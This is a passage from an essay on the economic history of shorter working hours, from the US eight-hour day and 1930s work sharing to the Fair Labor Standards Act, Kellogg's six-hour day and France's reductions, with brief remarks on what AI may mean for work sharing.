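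The method treats the causes as separate, but they probably weren't. If unions also raised wages, some of the effect attributed to wages belongs to unions. If union pressure produced a quarter of the boom's effect, for example, the unions' share would rise from 14 to 27 per cent. Whaples points out that his estimate also leaves out employers who cut hours to keep a union out, and that he couldn't match strikes to industries or union membership to cities. The estimate could also be too high. Unions grew during the war partly because workers were scarce and the federal government supported them, so some of the effect attributed to unions may have come from the labour shortage.

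Higher wages alone probably don't explain the boom's half of the fall in hours. Comparing cities in 1919, Whaples finds that 1 per cent higher wages went with a work week only 0.05 to 0.13 per cent shorter. At that rate, an 18 per cent rise in wages would shorten a 55.5-hour week by between half an hour and 1.3 hours, or 12 to 31 per cent of the fall. Huberman and Minns estimate that in the late nineteenth century, hours were 1 per cent shorter for 10 per cent higher pay, which would explain about a quarter of the fall. Comparisons between cities may understate how people respond when their own pay rises quickly, but much of the boom's effect probably still came from the shortage of workers, which let people refuse a long week and find another job.

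Electrification is the part of the breakdown most like the arrival of AI, since it was a new technology spreading through workplaces. Its estimated effect is also among the least secure, because it is statistically significant when Whaples gives more weight to larger cities and industries but not when he counts them all equally.

Steel is the best case for his view that labour supply mattered more than unions. Blast-furnace workers generally worked 84 hours a week. They struck in September 1919 and lost. Four years later, with unions in retreat, US Steel cut the working day from twelve hours to eight. President Harding had pressed the company hard, but new restrictions on immigration had also left fewer people willing to work twelve-hour days.

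### What economic historians think

Most specialists agree with Whaples that the factory week fell before the Depression primarily because of economic growth and the higher wages it brought. For *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?* (1995), Whaples sent a questionnaire to 178 members of the Economic History Association, half of them economists and half historians, and about 48 per cent replied. Among economists, 54 per cent agreed with this explanation and another 28 per cent agreed with provisos. Among historians, the figures were 63 and 19 per cent.

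In the same survey, 71 per cent of economists and 62 per cent of historians disagreed that the fall was primarily due to unions. The other 38 per cent of historians accepted that proposition, nearly all with provisos. Since 82 per cent of historians accepted the proposition about growth, some must have accepted both.

This is a small survey from more than thirty years ago, and its answers depend heavily on the word "primarily". Someone can deny that unions were the main cause and still think that hours would have fallen later, or less, without them.

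### The case for labour's side

In *Our Own Time*, their 1989 history of the American working day, David Roediger and Philip Foner make the fullest case for the workers' own role. They argue that the length of the day was the central issue for American labour in its most vigorous periods and united workers across trades, sexes and ethnic groups. Whaples notes the criticism that workers often disagreed about hours, as they did in 1886, and says the book doesn't examine the wider economic forces in detail.

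Both criticisms are fair, but the labour historians have a good answer to the statistics. The income effect may make workers want a shorter day, but Andreescu and colleagues argue that one person usually can't get it alone. If changing the schedule for everyone took both good wages and a credible threat to strike, there is no clear way to say what share of the fall each caused, because hours would not have fallen if either had been missing.

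Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, makes a related objection to Huberman and Minns, who treat pay as the main influence on hours. In a later version of their paper, they argue that workers in the "New World" of the United States, Canada and Australia worked longer than their high pay would predict. Henning replies that Australians worked far shorter hours than Europeans before 1913, and that we shouldn't expect every country to trade pay for time at the same rate. He suggests that once workers have an eight-hour day, another hour off is harder to win and they are less determined to win it.

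His own evidence is from New Zealand, where parliament's upper house blocked eight-hour bills through the 1880s and 1890s. A Liberal government set up a system of binding awards on pay and conditions in 1894 and passed a 48-hour week for factories in 1901. The hours set in these awards barely changed from 1930 to 1935. Voters elected a Labour government in 1935. In 1936 it made 40 hours the standard workweek for most employees, and award hours fell by more than 10 per cent. By Huberman and Minns's ratio, pay would have had to double to produce a fall that large.

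The timing is hard to explain without politics. But the figures are the standard hours written into awards, so a change in the law changes them automatically, whether or not people worked less. Henning also mentions that some of New Zealand's first British settlers got an eight-hour day in the 1840s because skilled workers were scarce. That seems much closer to Whaples's explanation than to Henning's.

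### The wave of 1919

Workers in much of Europe won the eight-hour day at about the same time as Americans. The International Labour Organization's first convention, adopted in Washington in November 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week, with exceptions, in countries that ratified it. A common standard weakened the old argument that a country with shorter hours would lose trade to competitors. But the convention can't have started the move to eight hours, because Danish unions and employers had agreed on it in May, and the Norwegian parliament was voting on an eight-hour law by early July.

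Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that fear of revolution was an important reason for the adoption of the eight-hour day. After the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, employers and conservative politicians elsewhere had to consider that they might lose everything, and an eight-hour day seemed a small concession by comparison.

Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* uses Norway as its main example. Parliament rejected proposals for an eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915, then passed the law unanimously in 1919. This was a real concession, since two-thirds of Norwegian union members were working 54 hours a week or more in November 1918, and the law forbade employers to cut their daily pay. The head of the employers' federation described that year's concessions as "insurance". By 1920 he thought the danger was receding, and the federation's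 members demanded wage cuts. Politicians later dropped plans to bring industry into public ownership but kept the eight-hour day.

Rasmussen and Knutsen tested the idea more widely using the invitations that Moscow sent in January 1919 to radical parties and unions abroad, asking them to help found the Communist International. Across 87 countries, the legal working week was 10.8 hours shorter where some group had received an invitation than where none had. *Reforming to Survive* puts the gap at only three hours in 1916, six in 1917 and twelve by 1919, roughly the pattern one would expect if the revolution mattered.

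The numbers exaggerate the effect on people's lives because Rasmussen and Knutsen count any country without a law as having a 72-hour week, so part of the gap only reflects which countries had passed one. When they looked only at whether a country passed a law shortening hours in 1919, invited countries were still about 40 per cent more likely to have done so. Fear of revolution is harder to separate from the ordinary strength of labour, because Moscow invited groups in places where workers were already organised and angry. Rasmussen and Knutsen adjust for the strength of social democratic parties, and they accept that the war and the new international standard also played a part. Their evidence from Norway is more convincing than the comparison between countries, because employers there recorded their reasons in their minutes.

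### Jobs and pay after the Danish eight-hour day

Denmark offers unusually good evidence on whether the eight-hour day shared out work. About 5 per cent of union members in Danish crafts and industry had an eight-hour day in 1918, and 95 per cent had one by January 1920. Weekly hours fell by up to 12 in some occupations and by much less in others. Gunnesmo and Hansen (2025) use that difference in *Labor-Market Effects of Introducing the 8-Hour Workday*, which compares pay and employment in more than 60 occupational groups before and after the change.

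Employment grew more in the groups whose hours fell most, so employers replaced at least some of the lost hours by hiring. In Copenhagen the new workers were mostly unskilled, and many were women. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the new hires made up for all the lost hours.

Weekly earnings fell when hours were cut. In Copenhagen, a 10 per cent cut in hours went with a rise of about 4 per cent in hourly pay, which left workers with roughly 6 per cent less each week. In the rest of the country, hourly pay didn't rise to compensate at all. Stronger unions in the capital may explain the difference, but the provincial figures also combine many local labour markets, which could hide some pay rises. In 1922 employers demanded a 15 per cent wage cut and an end to the agreement on hours. After long strikes and lockouts, workers kept the eight-hour day but accepted lower wages.

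So the Danish reform redistributed work, but workers who already had jobs paid for much of it. The result was different in Sweden, where the law required full compensation for the lost hours. Gunnesmo and Hansen cite research by Erik Bengtsson and Jakob Molinder that found employment fell in Swedish manufacturing exposed to foreign trade and rose in the rest.

In Denmark, the industries with more workers affected by shorter hours hired people and did not increase their use of horsepower, although many at the time had expected employers to mechanise. Where AI can do the work, employers could instead replace the lost hours with software, and a shorter week might then create no jobs.

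### Ford's five-day week

Once the eight-hour day was widely established, workers began to ask for Saturdays off. The pressure came especially from industries where most workers were Jewish and Saturday was the sabbath. Thirty-two large American establishments had a five-day week by 1920, and at least 262 did by 1927. Henry Ford's decision to adopt it in 1926 was by far the most important. About 400,000 Americans worked a five-day week at the time, and Whaples reports that Ford employed more than half of them.

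In an interview that year with the journalist Samuel Crowther, Ford said that people with more free time would buy more, including cars, and that a factory could make as much in five days as in six because the shorter week would push managers to find better methods. The first argument is close to the one Steward had made to workers in the 1860s, although Ford firmly opposed unions. Ford may also have shortened the week because Model T sales were falling, which made Saturday production easier to give up.

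Other employers doubted that they could do the same. By the 1920s many accepted that very long hours tired people out and wasted their time, as Josephine Goldmark had argued in *Fatigue and Efficiency* in 1912. But they thought the gains stopped at about 48 hours. A worker whose week was cut from 60 hours to 48 might work fast enough to make up much of the difference, they believed, but a further cut to 40 would just reduce output because the worker was already rested. Even the *American Labor Legislation Review*, a reformers' journal, was lukewarm about the five-day week. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt argues that business leaders of the decade had begun to see leisure as a threat to growth and encouraged workers to want more goods instead.

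Few employers followed Ford before the Depression. The average factory week fell by less than an hour between 1919 and 1929, and another series reported by Whaples, from the economist Ethel Jones, shows it rising from 46 hours to 48. On Whaples's account, the week should have kept getting shorter, because output per hour grew quickly and Congress sharply restricted immigration. Unions had lost much of their wartime strength. The 1920s are therefore the best American evidence for the labour historians, unless Hunnicutt is right that many workers had come to prefer higher pay to shorter hours.

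## The thirty-hour bill, Kellogg's six-hour day and the 40-hour law of 1938

The Depression cut the factory week by about a quarter in two years, and the federal government began to treat shorter hours as a way to share out jobs. Two presidents asked employers to shorten the week to keep or hire more people, and the Senate voted for a 30-hour limit. Bernstein's *Americans in Depression and War* estimates that about 12.8 million Americans, a quarter of the labour force, were unemployed in 1933.

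### Work sharing under Hoover

On 21 November 1929, less than a month after the stock market crash, President Herbert Hoover asked leading industrialists at the White House to shorten the working week instead of laying people off, and to keep hourly wages from falling faster than the cost of living. Hoover called this "indirect relief", as opposed to the money that charities and governments gave directly to the unemployed.

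The policy was voluntary. Neumann, Taylor and Fishback (2013), in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked*, suggest that employers may have complied partly because they feared that Hoover and Congress would otherwise support collective bargaining, as the government had during the First World War. US Steel became the model case. In December 1930 it was running at 38 per cent of capacity but had as many employees as a year earlier, because it had cut the average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4.

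Walter Teagle, president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, led a new committee to promote work-sharing from August 1932. He compared the Depression to a famine, arguing that if food were short, nobody would feed two-thirds of the people and let the other third starve, so employers should ration work in the same way. His argument assumed that the amount of work was fixed, which is the lump-of-labour fallacy. But that assumption was closer to the truth in 1932 than in normal times, since most firms could not sell more however many people they employed.

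Official estimates of the jobs saved differed widely. Hoover's commission claimed three to five million, according to Whaples. A Commerce Department survey in early 1933 suggested that a quarter of all employed Americans owed their jobs to work sharing, which would be more than nine million people.

The factory figures suggest a much smaller effect. Between June 1930 and June 1932, the average week in manufacturing fell from 44.5 hours to 32.8, and the number of workers fell from 7.56 million to 5.10 million. Had the week stayed at 44.5 hours, the remaining work would have employed only 3.76 million. By this estimate, shorter hours kept 1.3 million factory workers in their jobs.

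Hoover's policy was only partly responsible for the shorter week, because employers usually cut hours in a slump. In the downturns of the 1920s, shorter weeks typically accounted for 38 per cent of the fall in total hours, and layoffs accounted for the rest. If the same split had held after 1930, the week would have fallen to about 34 hours without any appeal from the president. The further cut to 32.8 hours saved perhaps 200,000 factory jobs.

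Neumann and colleagues give Hoover more credit. For each of 11 industries, they calculate how much shorter weeks contributed to the fall in total hours in three-month periods when hours were falling. The median contribution rose from 36 per cent in the 1920s to 52 per cent between November 1930 and August 1932. They accept that the slump alone would have shortened the week, and their evidence that Hoover's appeals shortened it further is mostly a list of companies that took part.

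Workers paid for these jobs through lower weekly pay. Someone whose weekly hours fell from 44.5 to 32.8 at the same hourly rate earned 26 per cent less, although falling prices offset part of the loss. Unions wanted shorter hours with no cut in weekly pay, but nobody else supported them. Many workers came to resent work sharing as a disguised pay cut.

### The thirty-hour bill

After Franklin Roosevelt won the November 1932 election, the unions tried to replace Hoover's appeals with a law. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, called for a six-hour day and a five-day week. Three weeks later Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a 30-hour bill, and in April 1933 the Senate passed it by 53 votes to 30. Some observers expected it to become law within a month.

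The bill had an obvious appeal. About 38 million Americans had jobs. If all of them had gone from 40 hours a week to 30, the same amount of work would have occupied 51 million people, almost exactly the whole labour force.

The sum depends on assumptions that were unlikely to hold. The unemployed would have needed to have the right skills and live near the work. Many of the 38 million were farmers or worked for themselves, so a limit on employees' hours would not have covered them. In manufacturing, the week had already fallen to an average of 38.6 hours between September 1932 and July 1933, which left fewer hours to share.

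For someone working 40 hours, the bill's 30-hour week would have cut weekly pay by a quarter if the hourly wage stayed the same. Keeping weekly pay the same would have raised the employer's cost per hour of work by a third, at a time when many firms were losing money.

Higher costs would have made it harder for American firms to compete with foreign ones, so the bill banned imports made by workers whose week was longer than 30 hours. Since even the international standard of 1919 allowed 48, the ban would have shut out nearly all foreign manufactured goods. British mill owners had made the same complaint a century earlier, but Parliament had shortened the working day without banning imports.

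Roosevelt at first supported the bill but backed away because the import ban made him uneasy and because business leaders persuaded him that a legal limit on hours could be disastrous. His administration instead drafted the National Industrial Recovery Act, which became law in June 1933. The act suspended the antitrust laws so that firms in an industry could agree on a "code of fair competition", and it required each code to shorten hours. Section 7a guaranteed workers the right to form unions and bargain collectively.

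Hunnicutt sees an unspoken deal here, in which unions gave up the 30-hour week in exchange for Section 7a and employers accepted the codes to escape something worse. Whaples notes that most historians explain the act in other ways. The 30-hour week did lose momentum quickly. Hugh Johnson, who ran the programme, planned to put a 35-hour week in every code, but about half of the employees covered ended up with a 40-hour week and nearly 40 per cent with a longer one.

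### What the hours cuts of 1933 did for jobs

Writing codes was slow, so Roosevelt asked employers to sign a temporary pledge, the *President's Reemployment Agreement*, from 1 August 1933. Those who signed promised to limit the work week to 35 hours in factories and 40 elsewhere, and to pay at least about 40 cents an hour. Under the agreement, the pledge lapsed once the president approved a code for the signer's industry, and firms could ask for exceptions in cases of great hardship.

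The pledge was officially voluntary, but refusing it was difficult. Firms that signed could display a blue eagle, and 1.5 million volunteers went door to door asking people to shop only where they saw one. Employers signed more than 2.3 million agreements, covering 16.3 million employees, according to Grossman. The average factory week fell from 42.9 hours in July to 33.8 in November.

This sudden change gives economists an unusually good test of work sharing. Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*, used census records of hours and employment, month by month, at individual factories in eight industries. Before August 1933 many factories had long weeks, some of 50 or 60 hours, but afterwards they clustered around the new limit. Fishback and his colleagues compared the jobs that disappeared from factories above the limit with those that appeared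 just below it, and found that employment rose by about 24 per cent in a month. Replacing every hour lost in a cut from 42.9 hours to 35 would take 23 per cent more workers, so the estimate is consistent with employers replacing nearly all the lost time.

The 24 per cent is an upper limit, however. It applies to factories near the maximum week, and those with shorter weeks may have lost jobs as the policy raised labour costs. The gains lasted through October and then gradually faded, according to *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), an American Economic Association article that includes an interview with Vickers.

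Workers with jobs bore some of the cost, as Danish workers had in 1919. Hourly earnings grew 9.4 per cent faster in industries that had worked long weeks than in other industries, but their weekly earnings still fell relative to the others. Someone whose week fell from 42.9 hours to 35 and whose hourly rate rose 9.4 per cent would earn about 11 per cent less a week.

Taylor (2011), in *Work-sharing During the Great Depression*, estimates that the cut in hours created nearly 2.5 million jobs nationwide in about four months, but that the compulsory rise in hourly wages offset close to half of this gain. Most of the remaining gain disappeared after the industry codes replaced the pledge. The codes let firms act as cartels, which keep prices up by producing less and so need fewer workers.

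Taylor's figure of 2.5 million is the effect of shorter hours alone, with hourly wages held constant. A modern four-day week at unchanged weekly pay would also raise the hourly wage by 25 per cent, so Taylor's smaller figure is the better guide to its effect.

Sharing out existing work was also easier than increasing the total. Neumann and colleagues find that factory employment kept rising after employers signed the pledge, but total hours worked fell. In industries where total hours rose between August and December, the average week still typically got shorter, so new workers supplied more than all of the increase. No other period in their data shows this pattern. This is probably the clearest case in American history of employers dividing work among more people.

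The model in Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth's online appendix (2023) implies that limiting hours raises employment but lowers total output, and that a hiring subsidy would do better. This result needs some caution because people without jobs in the model are better off than those with jobs, so it leaves out the main reason anyone in 1933 wanted to share work.

By early 1934 many firms were ignoring the 35-hour limit, and in May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act, but the long weeks did not come back. Wolman (1938), in *Hours of Work in American Industry*, put the full-time factory week at roughly 50 hours before the codes and 42 in 1937, and credited growing unions and new laws with keeping it there. The full-time week is the schedule a plant sets, so it was longer than the hours people worked in a slump. Vickers thinks that in many industries the 40-hour week dates from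 the summer of 1933, five years before the 1938 law usually credited with it.

### The Wagner Act

Roosevelt signed the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act, in July 1935. It gave workers the right to bargain collectively with their employer if a majority wanted to. For almost two years it changed little, because lower courts had ruled against it and nobody knew whether the Supreme Court would uphold it.

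The Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act on 12 April 1937. About 942,000 workers went on strike that year to make employers recognise their unions, up from 272,000 the year before. Union membership rose from 3.85 million in 1936 to 6.76 million in 1937 and 7.76 million in 1938.

Weekly hours began to fall almost at once, and hourly pay, which had started to climb a few months earlier, rose faster. Neumann and colleagues point out that both changes came before industrial production dropped sharply in the recession of 1937–38. But strikes themselves reduce hours, and the recession soon cut them further, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the unions. There is no sign that the unions spread work around more than before, since shorter weeks contributed about as much to changes in total hours after the ruling as they had before it.

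### The 40-hour law and the people it left out

The Fair Labor Standards Act began as a bill that Roosevelt sent to Congress in May 1937, and Black sponsored it in the Senate. Its supporters still argued for work sharing, telling Congress that long hours wore out some workers "while they keep the rest from having work to do", and that shorter hours would create jobs for millions of the unskilled unemployed.

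Unions were divided over the bill. Grossman writes that the leaders of the clothing unions wanted a strong bill, while Green and John L. Lewis, the head of the rival Congress of Industrial Organizations, wanted one that covered only low-paid workers without unions. Many union leaders feared that a legal minimum wage would become a maximum and that government boards would take over matters they preferred to negotiate themselves. *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2000), an article in the government's *Monthly Labor Review*, cites these divisions as a major reason the bill took three sessions of Congress to pass.

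Southern members led much of the opposition, since wages in their states were far lower. Members proposed 72 amendments, nearly all of which would have weakened the bill. A primary election finally got the bill moving. In May 1938 a Florida senator who supported the New Deal won his primary easily, and within days a petition to force a House vote collected its 218 signatures in less than two and a half hours.

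The 1938 Act lowered the overtime threshold from 44 hours a week to 40 over two years. These rules are headed "Maximum hours", but they let an employer have an adult work any number of hours, even 60 or 80 a week, as long as it pays at least one and a half times the worker's "regular rate" for the hours above the threshold.

Unions could also negotiate a different overtime rule. If a collective agreement capped work at 1,000 hours in 26 weeks or 2,000 in a year (about 38.5 hours a week on average), the employer owed overtime pay only after 12 hours in a day or 56 in a week. Congress in effect offered employers a flexible schedule in return for a slightly shorter year and a union contract.

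The Act left out most workers. In BackStory's *The Birth of the Minimum Wage*, the legal historian Risa Goluboff says it excluded farm workers, domestic servants and most people in shops, hotels and offices, and covered 33 per cent of the workforce. Grossman puts the share at about a fifth. They may be dividing by different totals, because the full labour force of the 1930s included millions of farmers, self-employed and unemployed people. Congress also exempted executives and professionals, an exclusion that still affects many salaried staff.

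### How overtime pay spreads work, and how employers can undo it

Overtime pay penalizes a firm for giving more hours to the same person. A firm that needs 240 hours of work a week and pays 50 cents an hour can employ five people for 48 hours each or six people for 40. Without an overtime law, either choice costs $120. If the law requires time and a half after 40 hours, each person who works 48 hours earns $20 for the first 40 and $6 for the last eight, so five of them cost $130. The firm then saves $10 by hiring a sixth person and limiting everyone to 40 hours.

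But the employer may be able to avoid the added cost of overtime by lowering the base rate. Before the law, a 48-hour week at 50 cents an hour paid $24. If the base rate falls to about 46 cents, the worker gets $18.46 for the first 40 hours and $5.54 for the other eight at time and a half, which is still $24. The employer has obeyed the law without hiring anyone, and the worker has the same hours and pay.

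| Weekly wage bill for 240 hours of work | Five people, 48 hours each | Six people, 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| No overtime law, 50 cents an hour | $120 | $120 |
| Overtime law, base rate still 50 cents | $130 | $120 |
| Overtime law, base rate in the 48-hour job cut to 46.15 cents | $120 | $120 |

The last row assumes that a 40-hour job still has to pay $20 a week to attract anyone. The firm then gains nothing by hiring a sixth person, and will stay with five if recruiting and training that person costs anything.

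The minimum wage limits this manoeuvre. In 1940 a covered worker had to earn at least 30 cents an hour. An employer already paying 30 cents could not cut the base rate, so the full overtime penalty applied and pay for a 48-hour week rose from $14.40 to $15.60.

Some employers of better-paid staff tried to keep total pay the same by setting a low hourly rate, and the courts often let them. In *Walling v. Belo Corp* (1942), the employer had paid a fixed weekly salary to staff who worked irregular hours. After the 1938 Act took effect, it signed contracts that set a low hourly rate, time and a half for overtime and a guaranteed weekly sum close to the old salary. Staff earned more for extra hours only once their total at those rates exceeded the guarantee. The U.S. Supreme Court held that nothing in the Act stopped an employer from paying the same wages as before, provided that the new rate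 met the legal minimum.

In *Walling v. Halliburton* (1947), the Supreme Court went further and accepted a contract under which an employee had to work more than 84 hours in a week to earn anything above the guarantee. In another case that year, it rejected a plan whose hourly rate came from a formula and bore little relation to how the employer really paid people. The law therefore limited the manoeuvre only loosely.

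### Tests of the overtime rule

Economists use two models of how overtime pay affects hours, which Stephen Trejo named the fixed-wage and fixed-job models. In the fixed-wage model, the base rate stays the same, so overtime pay makes long weeks more expensive and employers shorten them. In the fixed-job model, employer and worker have agreed on weekly hours and weekly pay, and the base rate falls so that the same pay covers the overtime premium, leaving the law with no effect.

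Trejo tested them in 1991 by looking at whether jobs with overtime pay had lower base wages. *Treatment Effects in Bunching Designs* (Goff, 2022) reports that Trejo and a later researcher found base wages did tend to be lower in jobs with overtime cover and long hours, but the gap was too small to cancel the whole premium. Some of the gap may also have arisen because less skilled workers took these jobs, and their wages would have been lower even if no employer had adjusted them.

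The early years of the Act offer a cleaner comparison, because it covered wholesale trade but not retail. Costa (1998), in *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, compared the two sectors between 1938 and 1950. When the overtime threshold fell by about 5 per cent, roughly the step from 42 hours to 40, the share of people working more than 40 hours fell by at least 18 per cent. Employers lowered base wages in response, but not by enough to cancel the rule's effect on hours.

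The effect was larger in the South, as the minimum-wage argument predicts. Southern pay was so low that the new minimum left employers little room to cut it. Costa (2000), the published version of the research, reports that the share of people working over 40 hours in the South fell by 23 per cent among men and 43 per cent among women.

However, the shorter hours did not lead to more jobs. Costa thinks that overtime pay may have increased employment in wholesale trade but that the minimum wage probably reduced it. The same thing had happened in 1933, when a compulsory pay rise accompanied a cut in hours and partly offset its effect on jobs.

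Average hours also changed much less than the share of people working more than 40 hours. Goff reads Costa's results as showing that average hours fell by 12 to 24 minutes a week when the overtime threshold dropped by two hours. Most people already worked less than the threshold or kept working more than that.

Goff's own study uses about 630,000 recent weekly paychecks from 566 firms, nearly 12 per cent of which show exactly 40 hours. To separate the effect of the law from custom, Goff looks at weeks in which someone takes paid leave. Leave doesn't count towards the overtime threshold, so a worker with eight hours of leave can work 40 more hours before the employer owes any premium. If the law caused the bunching at 40, these workers should still work 40 hours, but most work 32. Goff concludes that only about a quarter of the bunching comes from the overtime rule, and that the rest comes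 from a general habit of treating 40 hours as a week's work.

On these estimates, the rule shortens the week by about 30 minutes for hourly workers who work 40 hours or more and creates roughly 700,000 jobs among 100 million covered workers. The jobs figure is rough and also depends on how readily firms replace labour with equipment. Even if the law caused all the bunching and employers replaced every lost hour, it would add at most about three million jobs, or 3 per cent.

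Daniel Hamermesh and Trejo, in a study Goff cites, looked at California's extension of daily overtime pay to men in 1980. They found that a 10 per cent increase in the cost of overtime reduced overtime hours by about 5 per cent, which is close to Goff's estimate. The law therefore seems to spread work, but only slightly, and least where it would matter most for intellectual work. In professional, scientific and technical firms, it shortens the average hourly worker's week by only about six minutes.

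AI could weaken it further, because a higher premium on human hours makes software that can do the same work a better bargain.

### Keynes's forecast and the end of the decline

Keynes made his forecast of a 15-hour week for 2030 just as the American week was falling fastest. He expected living standards to rise four- to eightfold in a century. He thought that once people had met their "absolute needs", they would want free time more than further goods. Recessions might interrupt growth, and people used to hard work might find leisure difficult at first, but Spencer notes that Keynes regarded these problems as temporary.

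Keynes overestimated how much working hours fall as the economy grows. If hours responded to growth at the rate Andreescu and colleagues estimate for the past two centuries, his own growth forecast would bring a 48-hour week down to between 35 and 39 hours in 2030, well above the 15 he predicted.

Even so, American factories did less than the pattern suggests. The hours in this table come from Neumann and colleagues, who have no figure for the 1940s. The last column shows the share of a typical fall in total hours that came from a shorter week, with layoffs making up the rest.

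| Decade | Average factory week, hours | Share of falls in total hours due to shorter weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 47.9 | 38% |
| 1930s | 37.7 | 51% |
| 1950s | 40.3 | 33% |
| 1960s | 40.6 | 43% |
| 1970s | 40.1 | 31% |
| 1980s | 40.3 | 27% |
| 1990s | 41.2 | 20% |
| 2000s | 40.8 | 15% |

Across all industries, the workweek got a little shorter, from 43.3 hours in 1940 to 39.2 in 1988, according to Whaples. Much of the decline came from young and older men and from women with less schooling. The hours of white men in their prime working years hardly changed.

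Employers also stopped sharing work in bad times. By the 2000s, layoffs accounted for 85 per cent of a typical fall in factory hours. Ben Bernanke and James Powell suggested in 1986 that unions preferred to let junior workers go, and that unemployment insurance paid people who had lost their jobs but not those on short hours. Neumann and colleagues think these reasons explain only part of the change, because the 1920s had weak unions and no unemployment insurance, yet employers then split cuts between jobs and hours much as they did in the decades after the Second World War. A firm that needs fewer hours of work because of AI is now more likely to cut jobs than to shorten the week.

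### Kellogg's six-hour day

The best-documented case of workers giving up a much shorter week is at Kellogg's, the breakfast cereal company. In 1930 it adopted a six-hour day at its plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, replacing three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour shifts. The plant went back to longer hours during the Second World War. In 1946, 87 per cent of the women and 71 per cent of the men voted to return to the six-hour day.

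By 1957 most departments at Kellogg had chosen eight-hour shifts, and only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still worked six. The last department voted for eight hours in 1985.

Hunnicutt interviewed the workers, and Whaples summarises what they told him. Many said they needed the money to buy things and keep up with the neighbours. Two more hours a day meant a third more pay at the same hourly rate. Several men said they got in the way at home, and one recalled that "The wife always found something for me to do". People had looked down on a "work hog" who took more than a fair share of the hours while unemployment was high, but this criticism weakened when jobs became plentiful.

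These explanations fit the idea that workers came to prefer goods to time. Whaples warns, though, that people tend to retell their own past so that their choices make sense. The 1946 vote also fits this view poorly, because most workers still wanted the shorter day after years of larger wartime pay packets.

The desire for consumer goods also cannot explain why working hours fell less in the United States than in Western Europe. Western Europeans bought cars and televisions after the war too, but their annual hours fell by 21.8 per cent between 1950 and 1979, compared with 10.7 per cent for Americans.

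The cost of benefits explains this better. American employers increasingly paid for their workers' health insurance, which costs the same for a 30-hour worker as for a 40-hour worker. Keeping one machine running all day took four people at Kellogg's on six-hour shifts but only three on eight-hour shifts, so the short day raised the insurance bill by a third. Whaples says such costs led managers to push for longer days. In much of Western Europe, employers had less reason to do so because the state or a public insurance fund provided health care.

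Benefit costs may also help to explain why the American week stopped at 40 hours. In the 240-hour example, hiring a sixth person saves $10 a week in overtime, so it pays unless that person's benefits and training cost more than $10 a week, or half the weekly wage. Below 40 hours the 1938 law requires no overtime pay, so a shorter week saves no overtime, and any cost per head gives employers a reason to hire fewer people for longer hours.

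Pressure from employers is the hardest explanation to test at Kellogg's, because managers who wanted to save on benefits and workers who wanted more pay both favored the longer day. The departments voted on it, so management didn't simply impose it. But nobody seems to have offered the workers eight hours' pay for a six-hour day, so the votes only show what they chose when shorter hours meant less pay.

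Union leaders elsewhere also occasionally announced new campaigns for shorter hours after the war, then found that most members did not want them. High unemployment had made the six-hour day popular, so a large loss of jobs to AI might revive the demand for work sharing. But those job losses would also leave workers with less power to insist on keeping their weekly pay.

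## France's 35-hour week and whether shorter hours create jobs

The argument that shorter hours create jobs usually starts from a simple sum. A hundred people each working 40 hours a week supply 4,000 hours of work. If the week falls to 32 hours, the same 4,000 hours will employ 125 people. Unions in Europe's declining industries put the idea as "work less, work all", according to research by Alberto Alesina and colleagues that Dasdan (2026) cites in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. France has acted on the idea twice, cutting the standard workweek from 40 hours to 39 in 1982 and then to 35 starting in 2000.

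The sum works only if the employer still wants 4,000 hours after the change, and if five people on 32 hours are as useful as four on 40. The second condition often fails in intellectual work, where splitting a lawsuit or a software project among more people means they spend more time explaining it to one another. *Firm level effects of reductions in working hours*, a 2024 paper, makes the general point that if workers and hours are imperfect substitutes, the length of the week directly affects output. The sum also assumes that an hour of work costs no more than before and that an extra employee costs nothing beyond hourly pay, although employers have to recruit, train and equip people.

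The table shows what happens to the cost if everyone starts on $1,000 a week and the firm's output stays the same.

| | People employed | Weekly pay each | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 32 hours, same hourly pay | 125 | $800 | $100,000 |
| 32 hours, same weekly pay | 125 | $1,000 | $125,000 |
| 32 hours, same weekly pay, 10% more output per hour | 114 | $1,000 | $114,000 |
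| 32 hours, same weekly pay, 25% more output per hour | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Advocates of a shorter week at full pay often promise both new jobs and higher productivity, but higher productivity reduces the need to hire. In the last row, people produce as much in 32 hours as they did in 40, so the reform costs the employer nothing and creates no jobs.

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the assumption that the 4,000 hours of work are fixed. A firm whose wage bill rises by a quarter may raise its prices and sell less, buy machines, or move the work abroad. Shorter hours could still create jobs, but the result could range from 25 new jobs to a net loss, depending on what happens to costs and sales.

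The best defence of work sharing is that when demand is weak, as in the Depression, the amount of work can be close to fixed for a while. Slightly higher labour costs won't change a firm's orders much at such times.

Crépon, Leclair and Roux (2004) turn this disagreement into a test in *RTT, productivité et emploi* (RTT is the French abbreviation for reducing working time). If orders limit what a firm produces, it has to hire more people the more its output per worker falls. If the firm chooses its output based on profit, it hires only when its unit costs fall. So when a firm shortens its week and takes on staff, the change in its unit costs is a clue to why it hired.

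### The cut to 39 hours in 1982

François Mitterrand's victory in the May 1981 presidential election surprised most observers. His government raised the minimum wage by 5 per cent that summer and cut the standard workweek by an hour from 1 February 1982. Employers had to keep monthly pay unchanged for existing minimum-wage workers, and more than 90 per cent of all workers kept the same monthly pay.

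Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, used the French labour force survey to compare people who worked exactly 40 hours in March 1981 with similar people who already worked 36 to 39. Those on 40 hours were more likely to be out of work a year later, a difference that did not appear in the same way before the election. Crépon and Kramarz estimate that 2 to 4 per cent of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the one-hour cut. A second comparison, using firms that had not yet changed their hours by April 1982, found a loss of at least 4.1 per cent.

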